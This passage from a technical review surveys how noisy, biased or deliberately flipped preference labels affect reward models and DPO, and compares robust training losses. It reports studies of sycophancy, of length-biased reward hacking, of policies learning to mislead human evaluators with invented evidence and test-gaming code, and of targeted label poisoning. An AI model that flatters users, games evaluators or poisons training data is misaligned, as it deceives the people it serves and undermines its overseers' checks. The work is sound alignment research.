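where C is smaller for tighter clusters, and the angle between the clusters is large enough. More data moves this threshold closer to 50%. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 pairs shrinks its distance from 50% by a factor of about eight. For loosely packed clusters, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², apart from logarithmic factors, which matches the earlier results for classifiers. Close to 50% noise, the expected error rises almost in a straight line and reaches exactly one half at 50%. This is broadly the shape that Gao and colleagues found, with a gentle slope at first and a steep one near the end, although they measured win rates instead of accuracy.

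Im and Li tested the theory on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using statements that do or don't express a particular attitude. The model's representations of the two kinds of statement were further apart for a willingness to make acausal trades (deals with agents one can't communicate with) than for a desire to remove safety precautions, and accuracy on acausal trades withstood more noise, as the theory predicts. Tolerance for noise on the safety behaviour also increased with the distance between the average representations, which was 3.3 in the 3-billion-parameter model, 5.1 in the larger one and 7.2 in the larger one after instruction tuning.

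When the flip rate varies between examples, Im and Li expect the result to hold with the average rate in place of ε, but the mislabelled chihuahuas are a counterexample. Xu and colleagues' flips also depend on recognisable features, so the average rate predicts their effect poorly.

### When the original labels are already noisy

An experiment by Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, suggests how much noise a flip-rate experiment's labels can contain before any are deliberately flipped. They trained a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset, then reversed every label that contradicted the model's ranking. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the Reddit summaries. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on each version, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its responses with those of the same model before DPO.

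| Training labels | HH-RLHF win rate | Reddit summaries win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| 20–25% reversed | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Reversing a quarter of the labels improved the policy by 4.7 points on the dialogues. If the original labels had all been correct, it should have made the policy worse. The gain of 0.8 points on the summaries is too small to interpret, because with 4,000 test prompts the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points.

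The gain doesn't prove that 25% of the HH-RLHF labels are wrong. The reward model chose which labels to reverse, so the new labels are also more consistent with one another and easier to learn, even where the old ones recorded a genuine minority preference. But Wang, Zheng and colleagues, using a ten-model vote, also found that about 25% of the labels in the same data were suspect.

A flip-rate curve that starts from noisy labels is hard to compare with one that starts from clean labels. Some of the added flips correct existing errors, so the horizontal axis overstates the noise added. But an experiment with noisy labels also starts further along Gao and colleagues' curve, closer to the part where each point of true error does the most damage. Golden HH is less affected, since the Pythia model agreed with 98.9% of its test labels, which would be nearly impossible if many of them were randomly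 wrong.

### Small models and model judges

None of these experiments used a policy with more than 8 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues used fewer than one billion. Im and Li's comparison suggests that larger models may tolerate random flips better. When Xu and colleagues flipped 40% of the UltraFeedback labels, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 65.0% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for Pythia-1B. But larger models may also learn the patterns in non-random errors better, so these results don't establish that scale protects against flipped preferences in general.

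Mistral-7B reached 62.1% accuracy in the same condition, close to the Llama model's, but its win rate was 35.4%, compared with 56.1% for Llama. Xu and colleagues didn't report results for either model without added flips, so it isn't clear how much of the 21-point difference in win rate comes from the noise.

The win rates also depend on the judges. Gao and colleagues used the same gold reward model to label the training data and to judge the final comparisons, which makes the effect of added noise easy to isolate. But any bias in the gold model then counts as correct, so a win rate of 80% doesn't necessarily mean that people would prefer the trained policy 80% of the time.

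Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to judge the Pythia model and GPT-4o to judge the larger ones, with a prompt that gave harmlessness the highest priority. The judge may therefore have rewarded qualities that the flipped UltraFeedback labels barely affected, which could explain why the win rate rose from 56% to 65% while accuracy kept falling. Random mistakes by a judge also make label noise look less harmful, as wrong test labels do.

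## Preference errors that share a cause

If raters often choose the longer of two responses even when it is worse, a reward model can lower its training loss by scoring longer responses higher. The same is true of confident wording, agreement with the user or any other feature the model can recognise. Random flips share no such feature, and neither do the errors from Gao and colleagues' three generators.

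### How flipped labels become a length bonus

Suppose the better response is longer in half of all pairs and shorter in the other half, and raters choose it 90% of the time in both halves before any labels are flipped. Flipping 20% of all labels at random reverses 20% of the labels in each half. Flipping the same number of labels, but only in pairs where the worse response is longer, reverses 40% of the labels in that half and none in the other. In both cases, 26% of all labels end up favouring the worse response.

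Suppose the reward model learns two numbers, a bonus a for the better response and a bonus b for the longer one. The better response then scores higher than the other by a + b when it is longer and by a − b when it is shorter. The table shows the values of a and b with the lowest loss.

| | No flips | 20% random flips | 20% confined flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response wins when it is longer | 90% | 74% | 90% |
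| Better response wins when it is shorter | 90% | 74% | 58% |
| Learned effect of quality, a | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| Learned effect of length, b | 0 | 0 | +0.94 |

With confined flips, a model that ignored length would predict 74% for every pair, with an average loss of 0.573. Adding the length bonus lowers the loss to 0.503, and more data doesn't correct this mistake, as with the mislabelled chihuahuas. With random flips, any bonus or penalty for length raises the loss.

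The biased model still ranks these pairs correctly, but it gives the longer of two equally good responses a 72% chance of winning. It ranks a shorter response higher only if that response's quality advantage is at least three quarters as large as the one in the example. If the confined flips covered more than 25% of all labels, most labels in the affected half would be wrong, and the model would prefer the worse response whenever it was longer.

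A real reward model also has to infer quality from the text, which is much harder than detecting length. A model that couldn't detect quality at all would still learn a length bonus of 0.66 from the confined flips, because the longer response wins 66% of those comparisons.

### Length bias in trained reward models

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much reward models depend on response length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama reward models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues for which a language model wrote a good response and a deliberately worse one. They then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on each reward model.

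To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted responses into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. They also trained policies with a reward that depended only on length, up to a target. OpenAI models judged each policy against the model before reinforcement learning.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
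| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. The judges may favour length too, which would raise both win rates. But length alone doesn't explain their choices, because the longest of eight responses from the original model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD.

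The labels in all three datasets favoured longer responses only slightly, so a reward model's scores can correlate strongly with length without a strong bias in the data. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones across 14 common preference datasets, and that ten reward models all gave lower scores to concise versions of GPT-4's responses. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) also found a strong correlation between length and score in 4,000 outputs scored by a reward model trained on Anthropic's dialogues.

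These correlations don't show how many labels are wrong. A longer answer may contain evidence or an explanation that the shorter one lacks, and some users ask for detail. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) therefore questions whether the correlation between length and human preference should be zero. Singhal and colleagues' within-group comparison is stronger evidence of a problem, because it shows that the policy learned little besides length on WebGPT.

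### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false claim. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described each pair using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's views. A logistic regression predicted the human choice from these features with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the data.

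Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses, and agreement and truth conflict only when the user is wrong.

To test that conflict, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and scored responses with the reward model used to train Claude 2. A sycophantic response scored higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The 95% figure overstates how much the reward model favors agreement itself, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic response as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the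 plain corrections gave no details.

Newer evidence suggests a weaker bias in the labels. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly each response agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The study compared Anthropic's dialogues with Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' answers, and Community Alignment, which collected preferences in five countries.

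| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user made a correct factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that raters generally reward flattery. Their numbers are nevertheless close to those of Sharma and colleagues. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

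Even correct labels can produce sycophancy if users are usually right. A reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones may learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they audited the labels without training a reward model on them, so their results don't show how often this happens.

A small preference for agreement can have a large effect once a policy optimises for it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that under weak optimisation, sycophancy rises if agreeing responses receive a higher average reward than corrections when the user is wrong. Suppose agreeing responses win 56% of comparisons, a reward lead of 0.24, and the original model agrees with a false claim 10% of the time. The ideal policy agrees 15% of the time at β = 0.5 and 55% of the time at β = 0.1. If the original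 model agrees only 1% of the time, the ideal policy agrees 10% of the time at β = 0.1.

Real reward models also score other qualities, which can offset the preference for agreement. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, two of the measures rose, though the model was already sycophantic at the start.

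When a language model supplies the labels, one badly worded instruction can bias all of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. For social harmony, the judge was instructed to reward responses that avoided contentious corrections, even if the user was factually wrong. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with judges that either emphasised or suppressed each of 20 values. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the emphasising judges agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained with the suppressing judges. The gap was 0.3 points after ten steps. The researchers had chosen values likely to encourage agreement, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

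### When wrong answers become more convincing

A policy can also learn to write wrong answers that people are more likely to accept. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems. They then asked people to judge the answers, with three minutes per question and ten per program. The time limits applied only to this evaluation, although the study is sometimes described as training on rushed judgements.

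The training rewards came from three other sources. For the questions, one reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another on human judgements made without a time limit. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators, who mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers that people accepted, before training | After training | Change in overall approval |
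|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Questions, untimed judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Training barely improved the share of correct answers, so the higher approval came mostly from wrong answers that looked right. On the reading questions, the trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for the wrong choice. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

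The programming reward shows the shared cause most clearly. Its mistakes all favoured code that handles simple inputs but fails on harder ones, and the policy learned to write more of it. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness, and those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This supports the explanation that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the effect.

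The evaluators were no less careful with programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. The study covers only two tasks and models that are small by current standards. It also didn't vary the share of wrong labels, so it can't show how many such errors it takes for a policy to learn to exploit them.

### Raters whose errors lean one way

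According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), collecting more votes recovers the intended preference if every label is a noisy sample of the same stable target. That condition is hard to check because many datasets don't reliably record which rater gave which label.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that less consistent raters can lean in one direction. They used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 US raters scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For each rater and theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they divided the variation in the rater's scores within the theme by the variation across random selections of that rater's scores. They counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

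Raters with below-median ratios gave scores 13.2 points higher on average. The less consistent raters were therefore more permissive, and adding more raters with the same mix of habits would not remove the difference. The researchers then drew panels of five raters and labelled a prompt harmful if the majority scored it above 50. According to the main text, removing the less consistent raters changed the majority label on 18.6% of prompts.

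According to the appendix, 17 labels changed when only the more consistent half of raters voted, compared with panels drawn from all raters, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half voted. If the 18.6% counts both sets of changes, removing the less consistent raters changed only about 11% of labels. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since small panels vary from one draw to the next.

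A label can change without becoming more accurate. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity, so a rater who carefully separates mild cases from serious ones may have a high ratio. PluriHarms also contains ratings of prompts, not preferences between responses. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

### Deliberately flipped labels

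Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour on one subject can do so by flipping far fewer labels than would be needed at random. If the subject makes up 4% of a preference dataset, reversing just over half of its labels, or slightly more than 2% of all labels, makes the wrong answer the majority on that subject. Random flips would have to reverse more than half of all labels to do the same. This assumes that the reward model can recognise the subject and learns little about it from other pairs.

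In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) reversed labels only on pairs related to hate speech and measured how much this changed the reward model's overall accuracy.

| Labels reversed on the chosen subject | DistilBERT reward model | GPT-2 reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 100% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

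With every label on the subject reversed, the GPT-2 model's accuracy was only 3.3 points lower, a drop that a developer could easily mistake for ordinary variation between training runs. The table has no comparison with an equal number of random flips, so it doesn't measure how much more harmful the targeted flips were. Entezami and Naseh also cite earlier work in which a small number of added examples biased a model towards formatting such as lists, bold text and emojis.

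### What reduced these biases

Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to weaken the link between reward and length. One was to balance the training pairs so that the chosen response was shorter as often as it was longer. Another was data augmentation, which adds artificial pairs to the training set. The table gives each reward model's accuracy, followed by its correlation with length.

| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
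|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced lengths | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Data augmentation | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on two datasets but lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points on all three. That loss may overstate the harm if the test labels share the length bias. Augmentation reduced the correlation by a third to a half and didn't lower accuracy on any dataset. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) instead added a penalty to reward-model training, and stronger penalties led the models to rank shorter responses higher.

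More varied data may reduce the bias toward agreeable responses. Community Alignment had almost no overall gap in favour of them, and its raters often preferred less agreement when the user's claim was invalid. But its instructions and prompts also differed from those of the other datasets, so the variety of raters may not be the reason. Instructions to the reward model can also help. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before each dialogue, the Claude 2 reward model selected fewer sycophantic responses without further training.

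The evidence that larger models reduce these biases is weaker. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which sycophancy tended to rise with model size. Among the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Some models therefore rarely agree inappropriately, but the 14 models differ in training data and methods as well as in size.

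## Losses that tolerate flipped preferences

Choosing between two responses is a two-class problem, so the robust losses for class labels have counterparts for preference pairs. These preference losses differ mainly in how they treat a pair whose recorded label contradicts the policy. In tests with randomly flipped labels, the better ones beat ordinary DPO by at least ten points of win rate. Conservative DPO, one of the best known, does worse than ordinary DPO in most of these tests.

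### Smoothing the labels

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats each recorded preference as correct with probability 1 − ε instead of with certainty. If L is the DPO loss for the recorded order and L′ is the loss for the reverse order, the conservative loss is

(1 − ε)L + εL′

Chowdhury and colleagues show that this lowers the gradient weight of every pair by ε, from 1 − p to 1 − p − ε, where p is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded preference. The weight is zero at p = 1 − ε and negative above that point, where training on the pair reduces the margin. With ε = 0.2, the margin settles at 1.39. Under ordinary DPO, the margin keeps growing when the policy memorises its training pairs.

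Smoothing further compresses the margins that flips have already compressed, because giving the reverse order a weight of ε has the same average effect as flipping another share ε of the labels at random. By the formula for combining two sources of noise, 20% flips and 20% smoothing together act like 32% flips. If the correct order of a pair is certain, its margin then settles at 0.75, compared with 1.39 for ordinary DPO on the same labels. With 40% flips and 40% smoothing, the margin is only 0.08, compared with 0.41.

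### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues' own method, robust DPO, subtracts the loss for the reverse order instead of adding it:

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

This is Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss with the same error rate for both labels. To see why it works, let L₊ be the DPO loss with the correct order and L₋ the loss with the wrong one. The recorded order is correct with probability 1 − ε, so the numerator averages

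(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L₊ − εL₋] + ε[(1 − ε)L₋ − εL₊] = (1 − 2ε)L₊

The L₋ terms cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves the loss on correct labels. For example, at a margin of 2 and a flip rate of 20%, the robust loss is −0.54 for a correct label and 2.79 for a flipped one. Weighted by the flip rate, the average is 0.13, the same as the ordinary DPO loss on the correct label.

The negative value points to a weakness of the robust loss, which is that it has no lower limit. L′ exceeds L by the margin z, so the robust loss equals L − εz/(1 − 2ε). As the margin grows, L approaches zero but the second term keeps falling. At ε = 0.2, that term falls by a third of a point for each extra point of margin. If the policy treats similar pairs alike, the flipped pairs among them stop the margins from growing, but if it memorises each pair, it can keep increasing every margin in the recorded direction, including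 those of the flipped pairs.

A different correction leaves the loss alone and changes the prediction, as forward correction does for class labels:

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers has this form. In *Unbiased Alignment*, Wang and colleagues derive a loss for reward models and DPO that also has this form, apart from a constant. The table compares the gradient weights of the four losses at ε = 0.2. A negative margin means the policy contradicts the recorded label.

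| Margin in favour of the recorded response | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

Robust DPO gives both correct and flipped pairs larger weights than DPO does, and relies on correct pairs outnumbering flipped ones. At a flip rate of 40%, its weights all lie between 2 and 3, so each label counts almost equally whatever the policy predicts. With the corrected prediction, pairs that the policy strongly contradicts have almost no influence. With unlimited data and the right flip rate, both corrections lead to the same margins as clean labels.

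Chowdhury and colleagues also prove an error bound for robust DPO. It applies to a policy that trains only a final linear layer, with d weights, on fixed features. With n training pairs, the policy's average reward falls short of the best policy's by at most an amount proportional to

√κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

Here κ is larger if the starting model's responses cover the features poorly, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible margins. The proof assumes that ε is known and that the weights stay within a fixed limit, which rules out the unlimited margins. For neural-network policies, the corresponding bound on the error in the weights contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data.

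### Limiting the influence of contradicted pairs

The corrected prediction reduces the influence of pairs whose labels the model strongly contradicts as a side effect, while other methods are designed to do this. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reports that under the loss in Hölder-DPO (2025), a pair's influence first rises as the contradiction grows, then falls back towards zero. Dr. DPO (2024), short for distributionally robust DPO, guards against worst-case noise across the whole dataset. ROPO (2025) learns a weight for each pair and can discard a pair but not reverse its label.

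A large contradiction is useful evidence of a flip only after the policy has learned something. At the start of training all margins are zero, and later a correct label on a difficult pair can look the same as a flipped label on an easy one. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method can tell them apart from a single annotation. Suppose that a label is as likely to be flipped as not, and that the true margin is known exactly. The best possible test then still misjudges the label with probability

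1 / (1 + e^|margin|)

Annotators prefer the worse response 12% of the time at a margin of 2 and 38% of the time at a margin of 0.5. Finding every flipped label in a dataset requires margins of roughly the natural logarithm of the number of pairs. For 20,000 pairs that is about 10, so annotators would have to prefer the better response 99.995% of the time.

### A flip probability for each pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu et al.) proposes FA-DPO, which uses the corrected prediction with a separate ε for each pair. A logistic regression estimates ε from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the policy and their implicit rewards. The policy trains alone at first so that its margins are informative, and then training alternates between the regression and the policy. A pair has no influence if its estimated ε is one half, and above one half the gradient reverses, so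 training favours the response that the annotator rejected.

FA-DPO's features don't depend on which response the annotator chose or on the order of the two responses. For length, it uses only the absolute difference, so it can learn that annotators often make mistakes when the lengths differ a lot, but not that they favour the longer response. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the flips followed a rule based on features such as length, so the noise had much the same form as the model designed to detect it.

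Luo and colleagues instead estimate a reliability weight w for each pair and use it in place of 1 − ε in the corrected prediction. A pair with w = 1 trains as in ordinary DPO, one with w = ½ has no influence, and one with w = 0 is treated as reversed. Using one weight per annotator rather than per pair gives a model that Chen and colleagues proposed for crowdsourced rankings in 2013.

With one free weight per pair, reversing every label and every weight would fit the data equally well. Luo and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by starting from an ordinary DPO fit, which treats every label as correct, and by adding a penalty that keeps each weight w at exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts the label by more than a set number of standard deviations. The method therefore depends on the first fit being roughly right. It usually is when flips are random, but Luo and colleagues note that flips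 tied to a feature can prevent this even when they affect only a minority of pairs.

### Film reviews with 40% flips

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on a task with a known reward. GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model with under a billion parameters, had to continue the first 20 tokens of an IMDb film review in a positive tone. The researchers generated four continuations for each opening, scored them with a sentiment classifier that acted as the gold reward model, and formed all six pairs. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left 10,000 for training, and flipped each label with 40% probability.

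The table gives the mean gold reward after different numbers of training steps. It includes SLiC and IPO, the hinge-loss and squared-loss alternatives to DPO.

| Loss | 200 steps | 400 steps | 600 steps | 800 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
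| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The reported standard deviations are about what we would expect if nearly every review scored close to 0 or 1. If so, a mean of 0.88 implies that roughly 12% of the reviews were negative, compared with roughly 17% for conservative DPO. Robust DPO had a standard deviation of 0.00, so almost none of its reviews were negative. Smoothing did worse than no correction, as its double compression of the margins would predict. DPO fell to 0.72 at 400 steps and then recovered, which shows that results can change a lot between checkpoints.

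The researchers also trained reward models on the flipped labels and then optimised a policy against each with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The mean reward was 0.78 with the ordinary reward loss, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the robust one, compared with 0.99 without flips. Smoothing helped here although it hurt DPO. One possible reason is that PPO can still raise the reward when the gaps between reward scores are smaller, as long as the scores are in the right order.

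This test suited robust DPO well because the flips were random, as its correction assumes, and the researchers had removed the near-ties. Its advantage was smaller on Anthropic's dialogues, where they added no flips. There, robust DPO improved the starting Llama-2-7B model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. For GPT-2 Large, the improvements were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%, respectively.

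Of the four assumed flip rates tried with robust DPO, 10% worked best. The same rate was then used for conservative DPO, which might have worked better with another. The 10% rate isn't an estimate of how many labels are wrong. In the ten-model vote on the same collection of dialogues, about 25% of the labels were suspect.

### Later tests on language models

Wang and colleagues compared six preference losses on the two datasets from their reward-model experiment, using the same small Llama and Qwen models as policies. They tuned each method's settings and used GPT-5 to compare the trained policy's responses with those of the model before preference training. The table averages the win rates over the two models and two datasets.

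| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.7% | 69.7% | 59.7% |
| Conservative DPO | 73.7% | 68.0% | 59.8% |
| IPO | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.9% |
| Robust DPO | 84.3% | 79.5% | 75.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 84.5% | 82.6% | 75.8% |
| *Unbiased Alignment* | 86.3% | 85.0% | 76.8% |

The new loss beat DPO by 17 points when 40% of the preferences were flipped, but it was already 10 points ahead when none were. Errors in the original labels could explain part of that 10-point lead. IPO, whose squared loss does not account for flips, also beat DPO by 5 points when none were flipped, so DPO may have done badly in this setup for reasons unrelated to label noise.

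The reward models give clearer evidence that the correction works. Compared with the ordinary reward loss, it raised the win rate by 2.3 points on average without added flips and by 8.5 points with 40% flips. Picking the best of 20 responses depends only on their ranking, so the correction must have improved the ranking as well as the size of the score gaps. It may do so by making flipped labels harder to memorise, since strongly contradicted pairs have little influence.

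Wang and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback without adding flips. Their loss beat DPO by 8.9 points with Llama and 4.3 with Qwen. Dr. DPO, which had done well on the other two datasets, beat DPO by less than half a point with either model. For reward models, the robust correction lowered the Llama model's win rate by 5.3 points and raised the Qwen model's by 9.6.

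Luo and colleagues ran a separate test with Qwen2.5-1.5B and about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They gave conservative and robust DPO the exact rate of the added flips. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to compare each policy with one trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means a method fully made up for the flips. PLC-DPO, the strongest earlier method in the test, uses each pair's margin to estimate how likely the label is to be correct, flipped or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses.

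| Loss | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | not tested | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Robust DPO recovered most of the performance lost at 10% flips but only about a third of it at 30%. The two methods that act on individual pairs, PLC-DPO and reliability-weighted DPO, did as well with 30% flips as with none, which is hard to explain by their ability to find wrong labels. At the end of training, PLC-DPO applied its correction no more heavily to flipped pairs than to correct ones. Reliability-weighted DPO was more selective, but it flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11 to 13% of the correct ones. Both methods also beat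 DPO when no pairs were flipped. Some of their advantage probably comes from an effect of the weighting largely unrelated to finding errors, such as limiting how far the policy moves, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

### The cost of a wrong flip rate

Developers seldom know how many of their labels are wrong, and each loss reacts differently to a wrong guess. Suppose that no labels are flipped, that annotators prefer the better response 75% of the time, and that the developer assumes a flip rate of 20%. The correct margin is 1.10. Conservative DPO gives 0.62, while robust DPO and the corrected prediction both treat most of the minority votes as flips and give 2.40. If annotators agree more than 80% of the time, no finite margin minimizes either of these last two losses. Training then increases the margin without limit for both an 85% preference and a 99% preference, so the difference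 between them is lost.

*Unbiased Alignment* claims that its loss still has the right optimum if the developer overestimates the label noise. The proof assumes that every true preference is certain, in which case an unlimited margin is correct. The proof doesn't cover pairs on which careful annotators disagree.

Luo and colleagues measured the error in simulations of a linear model whose true weights they knew. They used 2,000 or 8,000 pairs and repeated each setting 100 times. The table gives the error as the distance between the learned and true weights, divided by the length of the true weights.

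| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Robust DPO | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Corrected prediction | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

When no labels were flipped, robust DPO's error was almost three times that of DPO. Every setting tried for robust DPO assumed some noise, so a developer could have avoided this by also trying ε = 0, which assumes no flips. The researchers chose every method's settings using correctly labelled validation pairs, which a developer with noisy data may not have. Reliability-weighted DPO lost little on clean data because it leaves a pair's weight unchanged unless the model's prediction clearly contradicts the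 label.

The large gains at 10 to 40% flips come mostly from improving the scale of the weights. The ranking of responses depends on the direction of the weights, and the average error in direction was about 22 degrees for ordinary DPO and between 21 and 22.5 degrees for every other method. Random flips didn't bias the direction in this simulation, so the corrections had no directional bias to remove. A language model can also rank responses wrongly because it memorises individual labels, an effect this linear model barely captures.

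When Luo and colleagues tied the flips to an irrelevant feature with a skewed distribution, the labels did bias the direction. DPO's average error rose to 34 degrees, the same as robust DPO's. The best method reduced it only to 32 degrees, compared with 9 degrees for training on correct labels.

Correcting for a single flip rate can strengthen a patterned error. In the earlier length-bias example, where all the flips fall on pairs whose worse response is longer, the better response wins 90% of the recorded comparisons when it is longer and 58% when it is shorter. Correcting for the true average flip rate of 20% raises the 58% to 63%, a margin of 0.55. But 90% is above the 80% ceiling, so training keeps increasing the margin whenever the better response is longer. As a result, the reward model's bonus for length grows without limit, whereas with the ordinary loss it would have stopped at 0.94.

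### Deliberate flips

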